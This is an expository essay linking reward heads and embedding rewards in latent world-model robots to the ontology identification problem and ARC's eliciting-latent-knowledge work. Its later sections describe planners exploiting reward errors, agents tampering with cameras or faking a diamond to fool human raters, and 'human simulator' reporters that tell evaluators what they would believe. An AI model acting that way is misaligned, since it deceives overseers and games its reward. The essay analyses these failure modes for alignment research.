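# What learned rewards over latent representations show about the ontology identification problem

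## How an objective is attached to a learned representation

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an agent's model of the world corresponds to the real things its designers want its objective to be about. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that an agent or person uses to model the world. Designers think in terms of blocks, cups and people, but an agent that learned its model from data may use quantities that have no everyday names. Any objective it pursues has to refer to the cup (or the diamond, in the theorists' usual example) through those quantities. The objective's referent is the thing or fact in the world that the designers have in mind.

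The ontology identification problem has a practical counterpart in robotics and in reinforcement learning (training agents by trial, error and reward). Engineers in these fields often define the reward on a representation the agent has learned, and can then watch what the agent does.

### From a camera frame to an action

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a system small enough to follow from end to end. One of its test tasks is Push-T, a two-dimensional simulation in which the agent, a blue dot, must push a T-shaped block into a target position.

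First, a neural network called the encoder converts the current camera frame, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, into a vector of 192 numbers. This vector is the latent state, written z, and all later computation uses it in place of the image. The image holds about 150,000 numbers, so z is nearly 800 times smaller.

No one assigns meanings to the 192 numbers, so any meaning they have comes from training. Maes and colleagues trained the encoder together with a predictor, a second network that takes the latent state and an action and outputs a forecast, ẑ, of the next latent state. For Push-T, the training data were 20,000 recorded episodes of frames and actions, with no rewards or task description. The training loss has two terms, neither of which refers to blocks. The first is the squared distance between the forecast and the encoding of the frame that came next. An encoder that gave every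 frame the same vector would make prediction perfect, so the second term spreads the latent vectors out into a bell-shaped distribution.

LeWorldModel's planner then uses the cross-entropy method to search for a good sequence of actions. It draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 time steps long. Starting from the current latent state, the predictor forecasts where each sequence would leave the agent, taking its own earlier forecasts as input. The planner scores these forecasts, keeps the 30 best sequences, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After up to 30 rounds, it returns the mean of that distribution as its plan. The agent carries out the plan, the camera takes a new frame, and the procedure starts again.

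*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same chain to a real machine, the Franka arm, which is a common laboratory robot. Its encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. An action is seven numbers that specify changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper. The planner scores 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which takes 16 seconds in total, and the arm executes one action before planning starts again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm reached a target position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and grasped a box in 25%. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the predictor to 8 billion parameters. When given a single picture of the finished task as its goal, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking an object up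 and placing it elsewhere.

The objective enters this chain only when forecasts are scored. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that in planners of this type, that score alone determines which candidate is chosen. Anything the designers want from the robot therefore has to be expressed in the score.

### Why engineers do not write the reward by hand

In the Push-T simulator, a programmer could write the score in a line or two, because the simulator stores the block's coordinates and angle. No such record exists outside a simulator. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the general case, in which the world has a true state and the agent receives only an image of it.

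To write a reward over pixels by hand, an engineer would need code that recognises the objects in the picture and then checks a condition on them. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that roboticists had instead tracked liquids with thermal cameras, objects with motion-capture systems and doors with attached accelerometers. Every new task needs new equipment like this. Building a separate vision system just to compute the reward also defeats much of the purpose of learning from pixels.

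Defining the reward on the latent state also has a practical advantage. The planner has to score possible futures, and LeWorldModel predicts these as latent vectors, not images. A reward defined on the latent state can score those predictions directly. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which introduced an early planner of this type called PlaNet, gave this as the reason PlaNet could evaluate large batches of action sequences quickly, without generating images.

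### Reward heads, goal classifiers and embedding rewards

A reward head is a small network, often a single linear layer, that outputs a reward from a latent state. In the linear case

r(z) = w · z + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. The training data are latent states paired with rewards, and a simple way to fit the head is to minimise the sum of (r(zᵢ) − rᵢ)² over all the pairs. The rewards rᵢ may come from the environment, as a game's score does, or from people. Singh and colleagues mention earlier work in which people gave numerical scores, and other work in which they picked the better of two stretches of behaviour; with choices of that kind, training raises the head's output for whatever people preferred.

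*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) attaches a reward head to Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. The head is a small network of a few layers that predicts a probability for each possible reward at the current step and the next several steps. Training maximises the probability it gives to the rewards in the recorded data. Dreamer 4 uses a policy, a network that chooses actions directly, rather than a planner. The policy trains on futures that the world model generates, and the reward head supplies the reward for each imagined step. The policy has no contact with the game at this stage, so rewards from the game cannot correct the head's errors.

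A head can learn only from the information the encoder kept. LeWorldModel's encoder was trained without rewards. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019) instead trained the encoder, predictor and reward function only on errors in predicted reward, so nothing in the training made the encoder keep information that does not help predict reward. A head added later for another purpose might therefore lack the information it needs.

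A goal classifier is a network that learns from examples of success and failure, and its output serves as the reward:

r(z) = log p(success | z).

Each training state has a label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p(success | zᵢ) over the successes and −log(1 − p(success | zᵢ)) over the failures. The reward is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain of success and strongly negative when it is nearly certain of failure. Singh and colleagues note that the reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the learning algorithm a signal of progress before the robot succeeds. In their system, a person supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a book standing on a shelf, and answers between 25 and 75 yes-or-no questions during training. The failures come from the robot's own attempts. Their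 classifier takes the camera image directly as input, so its lower layers serve as the encoder.

An embedding reward needs no labels at all. The designer supplies a picture of the goal, or a sentence if the encoder can also process text, and the encoder turns it into a goal embedding g. The reward is the similarity of the two vectors, commonly the cosine of the angle between them,

r(z) = (z · g) / (‖z‖ ‖g‖),

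or else a distance with its sign reversed, such as −‖z − g‖². LeWorldModel scores its forecasts by squared distance, and the two Franka systems sum the absolute differences. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) steers mobile robots by a similarity, after pooling each grid of vectors.

The only training involved is that of the encoder, and this makes the method cheap. To make a goal picture for the real robot, Zholus and colleagues moved the arm through a fixed motion and placed the object in its grip by hand. But a picture shows everything in front of the camera, and the formula does not mark out the object as the point of it. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the baseline cost is an average over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each. An object that covers two of the patches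 supplies under 1% of the terms in that average. (This is a rough guide only, because the encoder mixes information between patches.)

Results in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) suggest that visual appearance can greatly affect planning in a latent space. A plain latent world model that planned by squared distance to the goal embedding solved 72% of Push-T problems when the scene had one visual appearance, and 9% when it had 24. A different training method raised success with 24 appearances to 77%, so the images contained the information the task requires. The success rates do not show why the plain model did worse with 24. The distance may have measured colours and backgrounds more than the block's position, or the model's forecasts may have become less accurate.

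### What search does to a learned reward

Engineers usually judge a predictive network by its average error on data it was not trained on. But a planner uses the network to pick the candidate plan with the highest score, and a score can be high because the plan is good or because of a large error in the plan's favour.

A short argument shows that selection favours the errors. Let R(a) be the true value of a plan a, and let the score be R(a) + ε(a), where the error ε(a) averages zero for each plan. Let b be the plan with the highest true value and c the plan with the highest score. Since c scores at least as well as b,

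ε(c) − ε(b) ≥ R(b) − R(c) ≥ 0.

The choice of b does not depend on the errors, so ε(b) averages zero and ε(c) must average zero or more. The chosen plan therefore tends to be overrated, even though no plan was overrated on average before the search. The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and on how large the errors are relative to the real differences in value. With 300 equally good plans and independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer is overrated by about 2.9 standard deviations. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner may score 9,000 candidates in one search.

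Search also leads to states outside the training data, where the errors need not average zero. Singh and colleagues describe how a policy in training can reach states unlike any that its goal classifier has seen, and learn to return to those that the classifier wrongly accepts as successes. To prevent this in advance, the designers would need examples of failure from the whole range of possible states. Singh and colleagues instead asked for labels on the states that the classifier rated highest, because a policy seeks out highly rated states and so the harmful errors are false acceptances.

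Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how far a planner's search can go wrong. They ran the usual cross-entropy planner on published latent world models and executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. On a task called Wall, where the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the plan solved 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Within round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but by round 20 only 44% did. From then on, the planner's choices depended mostly on prediction error. The predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

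The effect varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost 8% or less. The Wall result came from faulty forecasts, not from the embedding reward. When Tian and colleagues computed the same latent distance for the frame the agent actually reached, it rose as the plans got worse, so the distance did reflect the failure. In the training data, the position records showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the pictures, and a model retrained on corrected positions solved 82% of the problems. A planner will exploit errors in the predictor as well as in the reward.

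Suppose a robot gets a high reward with no cup in its gripper. The learned reward may have referred to the wrong thing from the start, such as the look of a closed gripper in front of the cup, or it may have referred to the cup and been wrong about this one scene. The two cases can look identical from outside, but more labels of the same kind may fix only the second.

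## The ontology identification problem as theorists state it

Theorists began with an agent whose goal someone had already written down correctly. They asked what happens to the goal when the agent's model of the world changes, or when nobody can read the model. Later authors added the problem of learning the goal from people, which brings the theory close to that of a robot with a learned reward.

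### A goal written for a model that the agent discards

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose programmers write its first model of the world, O₀, by hand. They attach a utility function, U: O₀ → ℝ, which gives each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. The agent then finds that another model, O₁, describes its environment more accurately. U is defined only for states of O₀, so it gives no values to states of O₁, and the agent cannot rank its plans. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may contain no reference to atoms.

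A simple way to avoid the problem is to define utility on the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may manipulate whatever produces the signal.

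His own method keeps U unchanged and builds a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The new utility function is the composition U ∘ φ, which gives a new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. φ may also map a new state to several old ones, with probabilities that sum to one. If the old model has n₀ states and the new one has n₁, φ is therefore a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns.

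No one labels the states, so φ has to come from the structure of the two models. De Blanc restricted himself to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a matrix Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He also used a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. For every action x,

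φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ.

The first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating the result back gives about the same forecast as the new model gives directly. The two models must also agree about the sensors:

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

De Blanc measured the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searched for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total mismatch.

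He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four locations in a row. It can step left or right, and a step against an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten searches gave this φ:

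| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) by this matrix gives the new utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The map is less accurate in the middle. If the agent steps right from the third of the five locations, it is certain to reach the fourth. But translating into the old model, predicting there and translating back with de Blanc's matrices gives the fourth location a probability of only 36%, with 50% on the fifth and 14% on the third. The goal happened to be at a location that the sensors can identify, where φ is certain. If the goal had been to stand at the second of the four locations, the new utilities would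 have been (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The middle location would then have about half the utility of the second, and the original goal gives no reason to think that this is right or wrong.

Like a reward head, U ∘ φ turns a state of the new model into a number. Retraining an encoder creates a small ontological crisis, since the old head still accepts a vector of the right length but the numbers in it now mean something else. An engineer can fit a new head to the old labels, but De Blanc's agent has no labels, only two complete tables of transition probabilities. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and as requiring too much computation for large models.

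### The diamond maximizer

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes the task of writing a program that would use unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The article uses diamond because it seems to have an exact definition: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If no one can specify this goal, then probably no one can specify the much more complicated things that people value.

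The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because there may be undiscovered physics below the level of quarks. Even if they know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know how to identify what represents one in the agent's model.

AIXI shows why such a rule is hard to find. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its observations, and relies most on those that have predicted best. (The Arbital article mostly uses AIXI-tl, a finite version that limits the programs' length and running time.) Suppose the programmers want to replace the reward channel with a count of diamonds. They know what each program's output means, because it has to match the bits that arrive from a webcam, but the inside of the program can take any form. Even if a program contained a model of the world accurate to the atom, the programmers would have no general rule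 for getting from its code to a number of diamonds. In the article's most extreme example, a program predicts well because it simulates a universe in which an intelligent civilisation arises and does the predicting. To count diamonds, a rule would have to locate that civilisation, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond, if it had one. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds avoids the need for such a rule, but then the agent will arrange for its webcam to receive those pictures.

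The article next supposes that the programmers can read the model. An agent called AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. Its model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects, and it works on every universe the agent can consider.

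The agent then observes the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic will therefore act to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Its actions are hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect them to produce real diamonds.

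Arbital compares this agent to one that cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, and the comparison is exact. The expected utility of an action a is Σ P(h) U(h, a), summed over hypotheses h. Suppose an agent does consider universes made of quarks, but its utility function gives all of them the same constant c. Those universes add the same amount, c times their total probability, to the expected utility of every action, so the agent makes the same choices as one that gives them zero probability.

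People who made this discovery would instead decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would go on counting diamonds as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and states that no one has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for small finite models, but it needs an agent that can represent the new model, which AIXI-atomic cannot do.

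Rebinding can also require a decision about values. An agent that has learned about neutrons will discover carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The original goal treated carbon as a single thing, so it does not determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many but not all of the parts of human brains. Knowing more about neurons would not answer that question. The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" also has to refer to something in the new model. The article suggests treating such edge cases separately from the formal problem, which is how to rebind the goal to at least ordinary carbon.

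An agent with limited computing power would model things at different levels of detail, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep finding more efficient representations. According to Arbital, its most efficient representation of diamonds will probably change long before it discovers anything new about what diamonds are made of. This makes the problem relevant to present systems, whose representations change with each round of further training.

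A reader commenting under the article objects that the whole difficulty comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model. Everyone agrees, the commenter says, that this would fail for human values, and the serious proposals instead have the agent learn from perception what words such as "programmer" refer to. The same learning process could find the referent again after a change in physics. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but finds this a strange way to describe it. The recommended alternative is close to how engineers train a reward on labelled examples, so its success depends on what such training learns.

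### Goals that refer to a person's own model

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives an example of such learning going wrong. An AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds have a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but otherwise does not notice the genocide. The AI may learn that the person prefers genocides that go unreported.

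To explain the failure, Wentworth uses a simplified person who reasons perfectly by the rules of probability. This person models the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. The person observes only a few of these variables, such as the light that reaches the eye, and has to infer the rest, called latent variables, which include trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person's utility is a function u of these latent variables, and the person chooses the action with the highest expected u.

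The expected value is only the person's estimate of u, but the person wants u itself to be high. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily wants this to be true, and may never find out. An AI can raise the estimate by hiding bad news, as in the genocide example. To raise u itself, the AI needs to know what the inputs of u are, and these are latent variables in the person's model. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to those latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

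Sometimes nothing in the AI's model corresponds to what a person values. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, and no improvement in the AI's model will reveal what would make a ghost happy. Wentworth describes the resulting dilemma. If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a better model, the inputs of the utility function may be undefined. The second case resembles de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that the old model is in a person's head, where no programmer can inspect it or choose its states.

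The difficulty remains if the AI asks other questions. It could describe its possible actions and have the person rank those instead of pictures. But the person would have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model. The AI would learn even less from watching the person's behaviour. Choices depend on the person's estimates, so the AI cannot tell from them how far the estimates are from the truth. It also cannot tell how much the person values the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

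Wentworth thinks many concepts do have counterparts in other models. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern because it helps with prediction. Later formal work on such correspondences includes the theory of natural latents and a 2026 impossibility theorem. By Wentworth's informal standard, the cup in a robot's gripper is much more like a tree than a ghost. An agent that predicts what happens to cups probably has a counterpart to them in its model, and the difficulty is making the reward depend on it.

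### A second head on a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies that difficulty for models trained by machine learning. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and many actuators, which are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether samples of predicted footage look good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks the actions with the best predicted score. The robots described earlier plan in nearly the same way. An action sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, may score as well as one that stops a thief.

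To forecast the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to extract the truth from the predictor. They picture it working in two stages, first computing what is going on and then generating video. After the first stage, they add a second head, called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

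The reporter is built the same way as a reward head. In the most detailed version, the predictor encodes the situation as a vector of numbers z, and the reporter is a function of z and a question. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce the penalties that people assign to wrong answers. If the question is always "Is the diamond in the room?", the reporter is a network that maps z to yes or no and learns from human labels, which makes it a goal classifier. Christiano and colleagues also consider single-question heads like this. A reward trained on human judgments can therefore fail in any way that a reporter can. Dreamer 4's reward head is a partial exception, because its labels come from recorded game rewards and don't depend on what a person believes about the state.

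People cannot label the difficult cases reliably, so the designers train the reporter on easy ones. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people can tell from the video what happened. The designers hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI is in control.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend directly on which others, and a probability distribution for each node given the nodes that point to it. The two nets have different nodes. The predictor's net might have one node for every point in space, whose value is the material there, while a person's might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and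 "out of the country".

The reporter that the designers want is the direct translator. For each human node it applies a function to the predictor's nodes. To find the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds where the diamond is and reports which of the human descriptions fits. The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes from the predictor only the video and the actions, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that. In symbols,

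direct translator: r(z) = t(z)
human simulator: r(z) = h(v(z)),

where t translates the predictor's state into human terms, v extracts the video and the actions from z, and h gives the belief that a person would form from them.

On the training data, people always reach the right conclusion from the video, so t(z) = h(v(z)) in every example. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and training on these labels does not favor the translator. If people make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and gets the lower loss. The reporters give different answers only when a plan fools people. If the reporter's output is used as a reward, the planner will search for such plans.

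De Blanc's method fails in the same way. His criterion requires a map φ under which the two models give matching forecasts. If someone has tampered with the sensors in a state X of the new model, so that everything looks to a person like an ordinary state Y, then sending X to Y satisfies the criterion perfectly. U ∘ φ therefore gives X the same value as if the diamond were still there, even though it may be gone.

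Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to label cases that fool people, because those labels would separate the two reporters. A person operating the vault could tamper with it in a way that would deceive an onlooker, then label the result truthfully. But a reporter could also get these labels right by searching the human model more thoroughly than any onlooker does, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, might acquire the same knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. As a last resort, people could adopt whichever model predicts best. Ontology identification is the problem that remains in the worst case, where this model has no nodes for diamonds or robbers and people who use it can label only the footage.

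### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, one idea is to favour the translator by penalising complexity. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. With a small predictor, the translator should be simpler. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, while the translator's definitions may get longer as the predictor grows. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

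Christiano and colleagues worked through this argument for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. The predictor models every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and infer objects from how the counts change, such as a kind that has size 5 and moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator has to store how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

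A penalty on computation time looks more promising. Even a simple question requires the human simulator to run inference through the whole human model, while the translator can reuse the inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage shrinks when the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to look at very many of them to answer almost any question. The human simulator's computation time will stay roughly fixed if the training questions are not too hard to answer by human reasoning, and it then becomes faster than the translator.

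The designers could add harder questions, but these help only if the translator can answer them with little computation. Both reporters would probably fail to recover the contents of an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out that some well-chosen set of questions would give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

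A variant penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and the translator should be able to find the diamond before then. But the predictor can sometimes determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, no one will believe there was a theft, whatever the robber decides. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point is faster than one that waits to find out whether the diamond is stolen.

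Another approach compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose that an innocuous-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief. The diamond will then look safe about half the time. People do not know what the action does, and think that tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance. When the diamond looks safe, they will consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%, and almost never both. A direct translator reports them in 49% and 1% of cases, without this link between the two answers. Designers could penalise the suspicious pattern, but a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this would often be easy, although they did not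 consider the argument conclusive.

A public contest in the following January and February drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The organisers awarded $274,000 and gave a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One proposal penalised reporters whose answers change a great deal between two nearly identical internal states of the predictor, on the assumption that similar states represent similar worlds. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. In that case the honest reporter's answers would change more than the human simulator's. Embedding rewards rely on a similar assumption whenever they take a small distance in latent space to mean that the robot has nearly reached the goal.

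These counterexamples are thought experiments about the worst case. ARC rejects a method if anyone can describe a plausible predictor on which it would fail, however unlikely that predictor is. The counterexamples therefore show that labels and these penalties do not guarantee a direct translator, but finding out how often ordinary training produces a human simulator requires experiments. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

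### How far the four statements describe one problem

Christiano and colleagues regard Wentworth's problem as essentially equivalent to ontology identification, an older term that they say they use in roughly its original sense. But the four statements start from different assumptions, and a solution to one might not solve the others.

Theorists disagree most about concepts with no clear counterpart in the other model. For Wentworth, whether a counterpart exists is part of the problem, and for Arbital an answer may depend on what someone values. Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. Their "narrow" version covers only questions that already make sense to people and whose answers would be obvious to anyone who understood what had happened. For example, someone who runs off with the diamond and leaves a fake in its place has clearly stolen it, but it is unclear whether someone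 who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years has, and the narrow version does not require an answer in that case. A full solution to the narrow version would therefore not determine what a diamond maximizer should do about carbon-14, or what an AI should do for ghosts.

Christiano and colleagues think the narrow version may still be enough for safety. If an AI can reliably tell people whether they are safe and well in the ordinary sense, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. If it is ever unclear whether anyone is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. This reasoning depends on the assumption, which they state, that AI systems can keep people safe without first settling the difficult cases.

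The theorists also expect different kinds of mismatch. De Blanc's example of temperature and the AIXI-atomic story both depend on a discovery in physics. Christiano and colleagues consider this a useful picture but an unlikely event. If it did happen, they think scientists could probably follow how the new structures produce the old ones, and the right translation would be fairly easy to pick out. They worry far more about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's internal quantities are neither smaller parts of familiar things nor larger patterns made from them, and may not be anything a person would recognise as a concept. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the computations but could not make sense of many others. They accepted that the unexplained part might also consist of familiar concepts.

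These problems can arise at different times for a robot with a learned reward. If its reward head was trained on human labels, the head may be a human simulator from the start, even if the robot's model never changes. When engineers retrain the encoder, they face de Blanc's problem of carrying an objective from one model to another. The carbon-14 question comes up only when the robot encounters an object that its designers would hesitate to call a cup, and they can't settle which label to give it by learning more about the robot's model.

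## What has been proved about pointing an objective at the world

ARC's counterexamples are informal, and each defeats one way of training a reporter. Later authors proved theorems about parts of the problem. Their proofs required exact definitions of an agent, a belief or a concept, so the results apply to a robot's reward head only as far as those definitions fit it.

### Correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

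*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the story of the human simulator into a theorem. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with decision nodes and utility nodes added. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had used these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to analyse what agents have an incentive to do. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from the facts the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility node stands for the training reward, and the arrows into it come from whatever the reward depends on.

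Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings, but nobody measures it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the readings and none from sunshine to the utility node. The developers can check an answer about temperature but have no direct way to check one about sunshine. Likewise, whether a cup is in a robot's gripper affects the robot's camera images, but the people labeling those images have no direct way to check it.

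Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that produces a policy for each distribution, meaning each set of circumstances the environment might present. A jammed wind gauge, for example, is a change of distribution. Training covers only some distributions, and an agent is robustly capable on these if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each. An agent's answer is honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that in almost all environments of the kind they study, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding such an agent for true answers also rewards honest ones.

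But someone has to judge which answers are true. In the model, an evaluator gives a reward of 1 when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent will repeat them, as ARC expected of the human simulator. For example, if labellers mark a grasp as successful whenever the closed gripper hides the cup from the camera, the head that best fits their labels will reward hiding the cup. Random mistakes do less damage because the correct label is still the most likely one.

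The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

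The proof follows ARC's informal argument about the direct translator and the human simulator. An agent that aims at the truth and one that aims at the evaluator's answer both earn the maximum reward in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce either. For example, an engineer may correctly label thousands of short programs as working or broken but miss a subtle fault in a program written to fool reviewers. An agent trained on those labels may predict either whether programs work or what the engineer would think of them.

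The proof relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training may return any agent with a perfect record. If one of those agents is dishonest, developers cannot be certain of getting an honest one. Gradient descent does favour some networks over others with the same loss, but the theorem still applies because developers do not know which ones it favours. The theorem gives no probability of getting a dishonest agent, and it is compatible with ordinary training producing an honest one nearly every time.

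It also doesn't rule out training methods that give developers a reason to expect the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback based on the agent's internal workings. ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time would also give developers such a reason, if someone could show that they favour honesty.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which sets aside differences of ontology. Their result would hold even if the agent's model had perfectly human concepts, including a single variable for whether the cup is in the gripper. The obstacle is the choice of training scenes. If people judge every labeled scene correctly, correct labels alone cannot guarantee that a reward head tracks whether the cup is in the gripper.

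### Interpretations that make the labels true

An argument from mathematical logic suggests that even if training could rule out human simulators and force every reporter to translate from the predictor's internal state, the translation could still be wrong. In logic, an interpretation assigns each word of a language to something in a domain, and a sentence is true under an interpretation if the things it assigns are related as the sentence describes. Training a reporter is a search for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the teacher's answers true. Many interpretations may do this. One could assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if eggs and diamonds happened to behave alike in the training cases.

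A linear reward head can fit its labels perfectly by accident if there are few of them. A head on LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 weights and one constant, so for almost any 193 latent states it can fit any 193 rewards exactly, even rewards chosen by coin toss. It would almost certainly fail to fit 10,000 coin-toss labels, so more labels make accidental fits much less likely.

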